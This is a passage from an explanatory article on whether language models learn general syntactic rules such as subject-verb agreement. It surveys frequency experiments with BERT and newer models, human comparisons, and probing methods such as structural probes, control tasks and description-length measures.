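On nonsense sentences, BERT's accuracy was two percentage points lower for subject-verb pairs it had not seen in training than for pairs it had. If it relied only on memorized pairs, its accuracy on the new ones would be at chance. This is strong evidence against the view that correct answers come from word statistics alone.

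The first account also failed, because word frequency strongly affected BERT's accuracy. On nonsense sentences, BERT was wrong only 2.2% of the time when the correct verb form was at least 16 times as common in the training text as the incorrect one, but 62.5% of the time when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common. For example, "combat", which is also a noun, occurs 102 times as often as "combats", so a sentence that needs "combats" is hard for BERT.

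To check that frequency caused the errors, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, put back a controlled number, and trained BERT again. When the singular and plural forms were equally common, errors fell steadily as the number of examples rose from 1 to 10,000. BERT needed roughly 10 to 100 examples of a verb before it could tell whether the form was singular or plural. A person could in principle learn this from one example, because "All of the dogs dax" shows that "dax" is plural.

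Two probes helped explain these errors. One predicted a verb's number from its hidden state, and the other predicted the number that the subject required. The first probe often failed on rare verbs, and the two probes' combined error rate was close to BERT's own. This fits the third account, in which BERT has the rule but not the facts about the verb.

That explanation doesn't fit all the errors. In another set of training runs, Wei and colleagues kept one form of a verb at a fixed frequency and made the other form up to 100 times as common. BERT increasingly chose the common form where the rarer one was correct, yet the probe recovered the number of the rarer form as well as before. The experiment could not distinguish whether BERT had the rule but a strong preference for the common form overrode it, or whether BERT had no rule for these verbs.

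### Likely verbs and all verbs

If a model handles some verbs better than others, its score depends on which verbs the researcher picks. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the usual test, with a handful of verbs, mixes up two questions: whether the model can make any verb agree, and whether the verbs it is likely to produce will agree.

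They proposed a measure for each. Let L be a large set of verbs, and for every verb compare the model's probabilities for the correct and incorrect forms in the same context:

Equally weighted score = (1 / |L|) × Σ 1[P(correct form) > P(incorrect form)]

Model-weighted score = Σ P(correct form) / Σ [P(correct form) + P(incorrect form)]

Both sums run over all the verbs in L. The equally weighted score counts every verb the same, while the model-weighted score counts each verb in proportion to how likely the model is to use it.

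Suppose that English had only two verbs, and that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gave these invented probabilities:

| Verb | Correct form | Incorrect form |
|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.6 | is: 0.1 |
| exist | exist: 0.1 | exists: 0.2 |

A test that used only "be" would give the model full marks. The equally weighted score is 0.5, because the model gets one of the two verbs right. The model-weighted score is 0.7, which is the chance that a verb drawn from the model's own predictions agrees with "keys".

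Newman and colleagues applied both measures to BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with lists of about 1,000 verbs. These are the results for the larger version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters:

| Construction | Usual test | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author laughs | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| The bankers knew the officer smiles | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| The farmer near the parents smiles | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
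| The farmer that the parents love swims | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The equally weighted scores were almost always lower than those of the usual test, so a few common verbs had made the models look more consistent than they were. On the verbs that a model considered least likely, scores fell by up to 40%. (The model-weighted score is a share of probability and not a count of passes, so its exact size is not comparable with the other two.)

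Some verbs are unlikely because they make no sense in the context, such as "sing" after "The keys to the cabinet". A speaker still knows that the correct form there is "sing", not "sings". By that standard, the models of the time did not have a fully general rule. Their high model-weighted scores explain why this gap seldom showed in their writing, because a model mostly writes the verbs it handles best.

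In their 2023 survey, Chang and Bergen took results like these to mean that models may learn many syntactic rules mainly from memorised examples. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence on BERT and GPT-2.

### Very rare words in newer models

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, September 2026) examines this question in more recent models. It regenerates all 67 BLiMP paradigms using nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands, with 1,000 pairs per paradigm in each band. The common words occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of English, the rare words about 0.25 to 1.6 times, and the very rare words about 0.017 to 0.17 times.

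The program chose new words that met each template's grammatical and semantic requirements, such as a noun that refers to a living thing. The resulting sentences are odd but not quite nonsense. One very rare sentence that tests agreement is "A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes", which is paired with an ungrammatical version ending in "chafe".

White and Arase tested seven base models from four families with the usual comparison of sentence probabilities. They calculated the changes before rounding.

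| Base model | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words | Change, common to very rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% | −0.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% | −1.9 |
| Gemma 4, E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% | −1.9 |
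| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% | −2.6 |

As expected, the models assigned far lower probability to the rare sentences, but they also assigned lower probability to the ungrammatical versions, so their preference for the grammatical version barely changed. This preference was not consistently more stable in larger models. In the Qwen and Gemma families, it weakened more in the larger model.

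The small average hides large changes in both directions. These are four of the 67 paradigms, averaged over the seven models:

| What the model has to get right | Common words | Very rare words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a verb has a passive | 80.4% | 65.8% | −14.7 |
| "Himself", "herself" or "itself", by gender | 97.4% | 90.1% | −7.3 |
| Agreement with a regular plural or singular subject | 92.1% | 90.1% | −2.0 |
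| Agreement across a relative clause with an attractor | 66.3% | 74.7% | +8.4 |

The losses are concentrated where the answer depends on a fact about a particular word. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because one can readjust something but cannot flounce something. Nothing in the form of "flounced" reveals this. Similarly, "Every opa isn't slicing himself" is correct only because "opa" means a grandfather. (One paradigm fell by 24 points, but the program often couldn't find suitable words in the very rare band for it, so White and Arase treat constructions of that kind cautiously.)

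Agreement is different because a word's ending usually shows its number. A reader who has never seen "maskers" can tell that it is plural. Overall accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from 83.4% to 85.8%, although it fell slightly on both paradigms with regular plurals.

The gain across relative clauses appeared in all seven models. White and Arase suggest that common words can mislead a model when they form a familiar sequence with the wrong verb. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the ungrammatical "have" would produce the familiar sequence "sergeants have". In "This gamine who had homogenized most zombis has whopped some galangals", it would produce the unfamiliar "zombis have". On this account, unfamiliar words made the wrong verb less likely but left the grammatical information in place.

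This is evidence that the models use a rule and that something interferes with it. If they only remembered sequences, very rare words should have made agreement harder. But a model that applied the rule perfectly would have scored higher than 66% with common words. Attractors in relative clauses lowered the median model's accuracy by 24 points with common words and by 17 points with very rare ones.

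White and Arase also asked whether the sentences themselves had become unclear. Three native English speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 paradigms, including eight on which the models had declined and three on which they had been stable. In the eight declining paradigms, excluding undecided pairs, the speakers chose correctly 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare words. Undecided answers rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, and the speakers mentioned unknown words in more than half of those given for pairs with very rare words. In the stable paradigms, they were right 98.4% of the time with both common and very rare words.

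People and models had trouble with the same kinds of contrast. For the comparison, White and Arase measured how likely the models were to answer "yes" when asked whether a sentence was acceptable. On the declining paradigms, the models lost 6.7 points over all pairs and 4.2 points over pairs where at least two of the three people had chosen the intended answer, so unclear sentences explain only part of the loss. Because there were only three judges and each frequency band used different sentences, the human results help check the test sentences but don't measure how frequency affects people.

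A separate check on word co-occurrence is most relevant to whether models rely on memorized word pairs. White and Arase extracted pairs of grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and looked them up in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large collection of texts.

| | Pairs absent from the corpus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original BLiMP | 9.3% | 79.7% |
| Common words | 17.7% | 77.5% |
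| Rare words | 71.3% | 76.9% |
| Very rare words | 86.3% | 76.0% |

Between the common and very rare bands, most of the familiar pairs disappeared and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Familiar pairs helped a little. Among sentences from the same paradigm and band, the quarter with the most familiar pairs scored 2.2 points higher than the quarter with the least. The corpus is only a stand-in for the models' training text, which is much larger and must contain some of the missing pairs. Even so, if the models relied on memory for pairs, accuracy would probably have fallen further.

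### Do models make the same errors as people?

A model that does worse on sentences with attractors may still have learned the rule. People who know the rule make attraction errors too, so it matters whether the models' errors follow the same pattern. In the Italian experiment, Gulordava and colleagues found that both people and LSTMs did worse with more attractors, and that the drop was sharper in nonsense sentences. The models also tended to be more confident on the sentences that people most often got right.

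A harder comparison uses one clause nested inside another, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are old", where "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) compared people with an LSTM. When words separated the inner subject from its verb, people stayed above chance, while the LSTM fell below it. Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021) tested four transformers in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*. The transformers were nearly perfect, and better than people, when the inner subject and verb were close together. With three extra words between them, like "near the cabinet", the transformers fell below chance, meaning they chose the wrong verb form more often than they would have by guessing. A 2022 version of the study,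 *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, found the same with eight models.

Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, objected that the comparison between people and models was unfair because the people had received instructions and practice before the test and the models had not. When Lampinen put a short prompt before the test sentences, large models handled even sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen. Changing the structures and words in the prompt made little difference, so the models were not simply copying it. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hard sentences at the start of the experiment.

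Lampinen's reply weakens the claim that people have a general rule for nesting and transformers don't. The original failures still show what the models do without a prompt. Millière describes a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues that supports Lampinen's evidence. In it, models did very well on most constructions but not on clauses nested in the middle of others, where people were also near chance.

In Russian, researchers can test which property of an attractor causes agreement errors. In "korobka dlya kraski" ("the box for the paint"), "kraski" is singular, but the same form also means "paints" as the subject of a sentence. Slioussar (2018) found that Russian speakers were prone to attraction from nouns like this. In *Of Models and Men*, Bazhukov, Voloshina and colleagues (2024) gave 64 of Slioussar's sentences, in eight versions each, to a Russian BERT and a 13-billion-parameter Russian GPT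 model. They measured the probability of the verb after the attractor, as Arehalli and Linzen (2020) had done to study attraction in English.

Bazhukov and colleagues report some similarities between the models and people, with the GPT model somewhat closer to people. Their preliminary results suggest that the attractor's surface form matters, perhaps more than its grammatical number. If that holds up, some attraction errors in models occur because a word looks like a possible subject. A model could make such errors and still have a general rule for agreement.

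### How general is the rule?

For agreement, the evidence best fits the third of Wei and colleagues' accounts, in which a model applies a rule across words but has imperfect information about some of them. Memory for particular subject-verb pairs cannot explain why BERT did nearly as well on pairs it had never seen, or why newer models did better at agreement across a relative clause when the words were very rare. The account is still incomplete, because BERT also made errors with verbs whose number a probe could recover, and because attractors mislead newer models even when the endings make every noun's number clear.

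Other parts of syntax depend less on general rules. A speaker who has mastered the English passive still has to learn, verb by verb, that "readjust" has one and "flounce" does not. A model's failure on "flounced" may therefore reflect a gap in its vocabulary. The same kind of gap left White and Arase's human judges undecided on nearly a third of the very rare pairs in the declining paradigms.

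## How do probes find syntax in a model's internal states?

Wei and colleagues needed probes because nobody can look at the 768 numbers in a verb's hidden state and tell whether BERT has marked the verb as singular or plural. The simplest probes recover one property at a time.

### A probe for grammatical number

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a next-word model has the subject's number available when it predicts the verb. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model makes its prediction from the hidden state of "cabinet", so the researcher probes that hidden state:

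1. Run the model on several thousand sentence beginnings, and save the hidden state of the last word at one layer.
2. Label each hidden state "singular" or "plural" according to the subject ("keys"), not the last noun ("cabinet").
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the hidden states.
4. Test the classifier on new beginnings, preferably with nouns that did not appear in its training set.

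The classifier has one weight for each number in the hidden state. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

P(plural | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 that the subject is plural. Training the probe changes only w and b. The language model's parameters stay fixed, because otherwise the model could learn the answers during the test.

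Half of the sentence beginnings should contain an attractor, so that the grammatical number of the last noun doesn't predict that of the subject. At the bottom of the stack, the hidden state of "cabinet" contains nothing about "keys", so the probe should be right about 50% of the time. The researcher repeats the procedure at every layer. If accuracy rises at some layer, attention has carried the number of "keys" to "cabinet" by that layer.

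### A probe for whole trees

Grammatical number is a single label. A syntax tree relates every word in a sentence to every other, and Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed a probe that tries to recover all of it. They used dependency trees, which link each word directly to the word it depends on instead of grouping words into phrases. This is the dependency tree for "The trains to Paris leave":

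```
leave
└── trains
    ├── The
    └── to
        └── Paris
```

The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Trains" is one link from "leave", while "Paris" is three links away, although it is next to "leave" in the sentence. The distances between all pairs of words are enough to rebuild the tree, apart from the direction of the links, because any two words at distance 1 must be linked.

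The structural probe tests whether the hidden states contain these distances. A hidden state also carries meaning, position and much else, so the raw distance between two hidden states need not match the tree. The probe therefore learns a matrix B, which converts each hidden state into a new list of numbers, and measures distance there:

distance(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, treated as an arrow in space. Squaring this length can make it match the distance in the tree. Suppose every link in the tree has a length of 1 and its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Getting from "leave" to "Paris" then takes three perpendicular steps. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the direct line between them is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the same as their distance in the tree.

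To train the probe, Hewitt and Manning used the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with trees annotated by people. Gradient descent adjusts B to minimise the average gap between the two kinds of distance:

Σ over sentences (1 / n²) × Σ over pairs |tree distance(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²|,

where n is the number of words in the sentence. On a new sentence, the trained probe produces a distance for every pair of words. The table gives the true distances for the example, with invented probe distances in brackets.

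| | trains | to | Paris | leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 (0.8) | 2 (1.9) | 3 (2.7) | 2 (2.2) |
| **trains** | | 1 (1.1) | 2 (1.8) | 1 (1.4) |
| **to** | | | 1 (0.9) | 2 (2.1) |
| **Paris** | | | | 3 (2.4) |

A standard algorithm then finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. It starts with the closest pair, "The" and "trains" (0.8), and adds "to" and "Paris" (0.9), "trains" and "to" (1.1), and "trains" and "leave" (1.4). These four links connect all the words, and all four are correct, so the score is 100%.

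If the probe had put "Paris" and "leave" 1.3 apart, the algorithm would have linked them and never reached "trains" and "leave". The score would still be 75%, but the verb would be attached to the wrong noun. So a probe can score well overall and still miss the one link that matters for agreement.

Hewitt and Manning applied the probe to BERT and to ELMo, an earlier model built from LSTMs. These are the shares of correct links:

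| What the tree comes from | Correct links |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, before any context | 26.8% |
| Linking each word to the next one | 48.9% |
| An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT base, layer 7 of 12 | 79.8% |
| BERT large, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5% |

The most useful comparison is with the untrained network, which has the same structure as ELMo's first layer but random parameters. The gain of 17 points over it must therefore come from what ELMo learned in pretraining. A second version of the probe estimates how deep each word lies in the tree. With BERT large, it identified the top word in 90% of sentences, compared with 64% for the untrained network. The lists that B produces need only 64 to 128 numbers, compared with 1,024 in each of BERT large's hidden states, and longer lists don't improve the results.

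*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, connects it to agreement. In the syntax tree of "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one step from "was" and "store" is four. A model that represented these distances could find the right subject by picking the noun closest to the verb in the tree. The post shows four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe kept the subject and verb close together in all four, although it made other mistakes. These examples are only an illustration, and a larger test later gave a less favourable result.

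### Which layers?

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) was an influential early study of where syntax is located in a model. Older language software often worked as a pipeline, in which one program labelled parts of speech, the next found the sentence structure, and later ones worked out the meaning. Tenney and colleagues trained probes on BERT for eight such tasks and found a similar order in its layers. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependency links, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

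The order was an average, and individual sentences often departed from it. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They labelled it as an organisation, the sports team, only after higher layers had encoded that Toronto was the one being "smoked".

The locations also depended on how they were measured. When Tenney and colleagues gave the probes one more layer at a time, performance on many tasks improved most within the first seven of BERT large's 24 layers. When the probes could use all the layers at once, they relied most on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow cues are enough for easy cases, while harder cases need more processing.

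In their 2026 review, Graichen and colleagues found 56 studies that reported where probes worked best, most often in the middle layers. These studies usually found that syntax was easier to recover from those layers, not that it was absent from the others. Graichen and colleagues therefore favour a gradual, overlapping build-up over a strict pipeline. They also note that researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers in different places.

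Graichen and colleagues checked the outcomes of 147 probing studies and found that 85% recovered syntactic information. They caution that this figure may be too high, since researchers are more likely to publish a positive result than a failure. They also found no large differences in success between areas of syntax, whereas models' scores on behavioural tests vary a lot between areas, so a successful probe is a poor guide to how well a model handles a construction.

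### Does the probe learn the task itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might produce correct answers without finding any syntax in the model. Suppose a hidden state identifies the word "keys" and nothing more. A probe with enough capacity could memorise that "keys" is plural, "cabinet" is singular, and so on for thousands of words. Its accuracy would be high, but its knowledge of number would come from its own training rather than from the hidden state.

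Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their main task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Cat" might always be a preposition, for example. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

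selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They compared a linear probe with a small neural network that had one hidden layer, using hidden states from ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

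All three probes did about equally well on parts of speech, but the large network learned random labels almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech than the linear probe's 97.2%. Reducing the network to ten hidden units barely lowered its accuracy and made it much more selective.

The 45 labels distinguish singular from plural proper nouns, and the large network often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names like "Environmental Systems Co.", where the correct label is singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the large network found separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" in the hidden state and combined them itself.

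Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have scored higher on accuracy because it makes individual words easier to identify, which helps the probe predict their parts of speech.

Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise, which doesn't establish how much it memorised on the real task. Researchers also haven't agreed on how selective a probe must be. Assigning random labels to words tests for only one shortcut, so a selective probe might still rely on another, such as how close two words are in the sentence.

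Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how hard the labels are to learn. In their example, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. Sending a label takes about 0.01 bits if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and a full bit if the probability is 0.5. But Bob also needs the probe, so a complicated probe makes the message longer.

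One way to include this cost is to have Alice and Bob train the same probe in stages. Alice sends a first small batch of labels without any help from a probe. Both then train a probe on that batch, Alice uses it to compress the next batch, and they train again on everything sent so far. For n examples with K possible labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ P(next batch of labels | hidden states, probe trained on all earlier batches),

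where t₁ is the size of the first batch. A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples compresses nearly all of the data well, while one that has to memorise thousands of words compresses the early batches badly.

Voita and Titov applied this method to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a large neural probe that had low selectivity. The table gives the results for their other method, which measures the probe's description length directly. The results of the two methods agreed closely.

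| ELMo hidden states | Accuracy: real / random labels | Description length: real / random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors before context | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 kilobits |
| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 kilobits |
| Second layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 kilobits |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with random labels than with real parts of speech, yet the real labels took fewer bits. On the first layer, accuracy differed by less than six points, but the random labels took more than five times as many bits. The number of bits also stayed stable across ten probe designs even though accuracy varied, so researchers do not need to search for a probe of the right size.

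Measuring description length addresses this doubt better than selectivity alone. If a probe can learn the labels from few examples with a simple rule, the regularity must already be in the hidden states. But a short description length doesn't show which regularity the probe found. Real part-of-speech labels took fairly few bits to encode even from word vectors without context, because most words have the same part of speech in most of their uses. A probe could therefore have a short description length and still rely mainly on the identity of each word.

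### The same hidden states, different scores

A probe's score also depends on the sentences it learns from. *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection* (Davis, Bryant and colleagues, 2022) trained linear probes to find one kind of error, a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, as in "The train are a good option for long trips". One set of probes learned from 1,936 sentences in essays by learners of English, and another from the same number of sentences that Wikipedia editors had corrected. The paper then tested both sets of probes on Marvin and Linzen's agreement sentences.

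The scores are F1 values, which combine the share of flagged words that are real errors with the share of real errors that the probe flags. A perfect score is 1. The table gives the best layer for each model.

| Model | Trained on learners' essays | Trained on Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| BERT | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Flagging every verb | 0.43 | 0.43 |

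BERT's hidden states for the test sentences were identical in both columns, so the drop from 0.89 to 0.73 came entirely from the probe's training text. Davis and colleagues conclude that BERT does not encode agreement errors robustly. They acknowledge that the essays may simply have been more like the test sentences.

Their results were steadier when the verbs changed. After they removed all the test verbs except "be" from the training text, the BERT probes' scores fell by at most about 0.05, and only with the smallest training set. The probes had evidently learned something more general than a list of verbs.

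GPT-2's low score is harder to interpret. A larger version of GPT-2 came close to human accuracy on agreement in BLiMP, so the model family can choose the right verb. Davis and colleagues consider differences in training method and training text but do not settle on a cause. GPT-2 uses the hidden state at a verb to predict the next word, which may not require a record of whether the verb was correct. Even when a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form the probe can't read.

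The best layer also varied, being the last of 12 for BERT and the fifth for RoBERTa. The general finding about middle layers is therefore a weak guide to where a particular model holds a particular kind of information.

### Nearby words and varied words

The structural probe has a more specific weakness. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained the probe and an extended version, which also recovers the direction and type of each link, on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT large. They tested both on ordinary web text and on 80,000 generated sentences in which they could vary one feature at a time.

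The probes were much less accurate when linked words were far apart in the sentence. In "The mouse quickly and silently moves", the three words between "mouse" and "moves" lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 points. Links deep in the tree were also harder to recover. How predictable the words were made little difference, which is some evidence that the probes were not just picking up common word combinations. The probes also did much better overall than raw distances between hidden states.

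The probe failed even on "The keys to the cabinet are big." It tended to link "are" to both "keys" and "cabinet", and it produced more wrong trees than correct ones for sentences of this type. The problem was less severe with BERT, whose hidden state for each word depends on the words before and after it.

In agreement tests, models make more errors when a noun between the subject and the verb differs from the subject in number. The probe instead made more errors when the two nouns had the same number. Number doesn't help to identify the subject in "The mouse by the cat moves", where both nouns match the verb, but it does in "The mouse by the cats moves", where only "mouse" matches. The probe's tree thus seems to reflect partly which words match in number, and not only how the sentence is built.

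Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several explanations. Most links in the probe's training text connect neighbouring words, so the probe may have learned to favour such links. The model may represent trees in a way that no linear probe can recover accurately, or its representation of the tree may be faulty. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) examines the distance effect separately for 42 types of dependency link. In BERT base, the probe did very well on links within fixed expressions and on links between a passive verb and its "was". It did badly on links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". This type of clause link is about as common in the text as the passive link, so frequency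 does not explain the gap between them.

The probe did worse on types of link that usually span more words, and on types whose head words vary more in meaning. The average and spread of the distances and the variety of the heads explained 74% of the variation in its performance between link types. The same pattern appeared in four other models, including GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of varied heads as a limit on abstraction in language models. A fully abstract representation of "subject of" would be the same for every verb, whether "leave" or "rattle". That may be right, but the probe has to fit all 42 types with a single matrix, and varied links could be harder for it to learn even if the model represented them well. Vigneaux and colleagues also say nobody has shown that the models use the structure the probe detects.

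### Predicting hidden states from syntax

Most of these probes don't separate syntax from word identity. The two are closely related, so a probe that appears to read syntax may mostly be recognising words. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an encoding probe, which predicts a hidden state from a list of linguistic properties, whereas an ordinary probe predicts a property from a hidden state. The researchers then remove some of the properties and measure how much worse the prediction becomes.

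The measure is unexplained variance, the share of variance in the hidden states that the probe fails to predict. Suppose word meaning and syntax together leave 50% unexplained, and word meaning alone leaves 55%. Syntax then explains five percentage points that word meaning does not. If removing syntax left the unexplained variance unchanged, ordinary syntactic probes could be succeeding entirely because of word identity.

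Shen and colleagues tested BERT base on the text of audiobooks. They represented each word's meaning with numbers from fastText, which gives a word the same numbers in every context, and its syntax with properties including its part of speech, its type of dependency link and its depth in the tree. Removing either the meanings or the syntax made prediction worse, and removing the meanings hurt it more. The hidden states therefore contain something related to syntax that the fastText numbers do not capture.

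It is less clear how much of that is syntax, because the syntactic properties also included the word's position and the length of the sentence, which BERT could represent without representing a syntax tree. Shen and colleagues warn that a group of properties can appear more important simply because it contains more numbers.

The encoding probe can also show that information is easy to recover but makes up very little of a hidden state. In a speech model fine-tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from the top layers, but they contributed almost nothing to the hidden states there. Like the other probes, the encoding probe cannot show whether a model uses the information.

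## Does a model use the syntax that a probe finds?

Control tasks and description length address the concern that a probe has learned the answers by itself, but they do not show whether the model uses what the probe finds.

### Do probe scores predict grammar scores?

If models rely on the trees that probes find, models with clearer trees might be expected to do better on grammar tests. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues checked this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Mistral and several versions of Llama. They trained three syntactic probes on each model:

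- the structural probe, which recovers the distances between words in a dependency tree;
- an orthogonal version of it, which can only rotate and stretch the hidden states and is less prone to memorising its training trees;
- a head-word probe, which picks the word that each word depends on, and so recovers the direction of the links as well.

A model with better hidden states in general might do well on both probes and grammar tests, even if the two were otherwise unrelated. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe, which recovers how similar two words are according to word vectors that ignore context. It compares only words with the same part of speech, so syntax should help it little.

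For each model, they averaged the probe's score over the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and compared it with the model's accuracy on the BLiMP pairs. With one data point per model, they fitted a straight line:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

A second version of the equation added the control probe's score. The table gives the first version's results. The p-value is the probability of getting a slope at least this far from zero if probe scores and accuracy were unrelated.

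| Probe | Slope β₁, all of BLiMP | p-value | Slope β₁, subject-verb agreement | p-value, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | −0.108 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | −0.119 | 1.0 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.205 | 1.0 |

None of the probes significantly predicted overall accuracy, and the best explained about 5% of the variation between models. Models with higher probe scores were slightly less accurate on subject-verb agreement. Among BLiMP's 13 phenomena, the syntactic probes significantly predicted accuracy only for words like "himself" and "herself", and only two of the probes did so. But the control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so a probe can predict accuracy on one phenomenon without capturing any syntax.

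Agarwal and colleagues also compared probes and models pair by pair. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the important link is between "prints" and "aggravate". If a model uses that link to choose the verb, it should tend to pass the pairs where the probe finds the link and fail the others. They tested this on two difficult agreement paradigms and on two paradigms with sentences like "Marcus had remembered who some lady disliked", where the link is between "who" and "disliked".

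In three of the four paradigms, the two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of pairs for most models. The figures would be similar if the outcomes were unrelated. For example, if a probe found the link in 60% of sentences and the model passed 70% of pairs, the two would match by chance in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of cases. Scores for whole trees were not much better at predicting whether a model passed a pair. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they passed than for those they failed.

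### What the missing correlation means

The negative result from Agarwal and colleagues leaves open whether models use what probes find, although they argue that it preempts the question. If all 32 models used their trees to choose verbs, and all the trees were good enough for that, differences in BLiMP accuracy would come from other things, such as whether a model has learned that "flounce" has no passive, a fact that no dependency tree contains.

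The comparison between models is also a weak test because their overall BLiMP accuracy varies little, from roughly 78% to 86%. The structural probe's slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval for the slope of about −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, a probe score ten points higher would go with three more points on BLiMP, which is substantial when the models span only about eight points.

The pair-by-pair result is harder to dismiss because it compares sentences within a single model. But it relies on the assumption that when the probe misses a link, the model has missed it too. Diego-Simón and colleagues showed that the structural probe makes systematic errors, even on sentences as simple as "The keys to the cabinet are big", so the probe could miss a link that the model represents in some other way.

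The trees may also be in the wrong format. In "The plays about art have alarmed Mitchell", the verb that agrees with "plays" is "have", but the annotation scheme links "plays" to "alarmed". Agarwal and colleagues left such sentences out of the pair-by-pair comparison, which reduced the two agreement paradigms from 1,000 pairs each to 236 and 345. They still trained the probes on trees that follow this convention. A model could choose "have" correctly using a different kind of structure, or using only a few facts about the sentence, such as where a relative clause ends.

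The study does show that a probe score is a poor substitute for a grammar test. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes.

### Correcting an LSTM in mid-sentence

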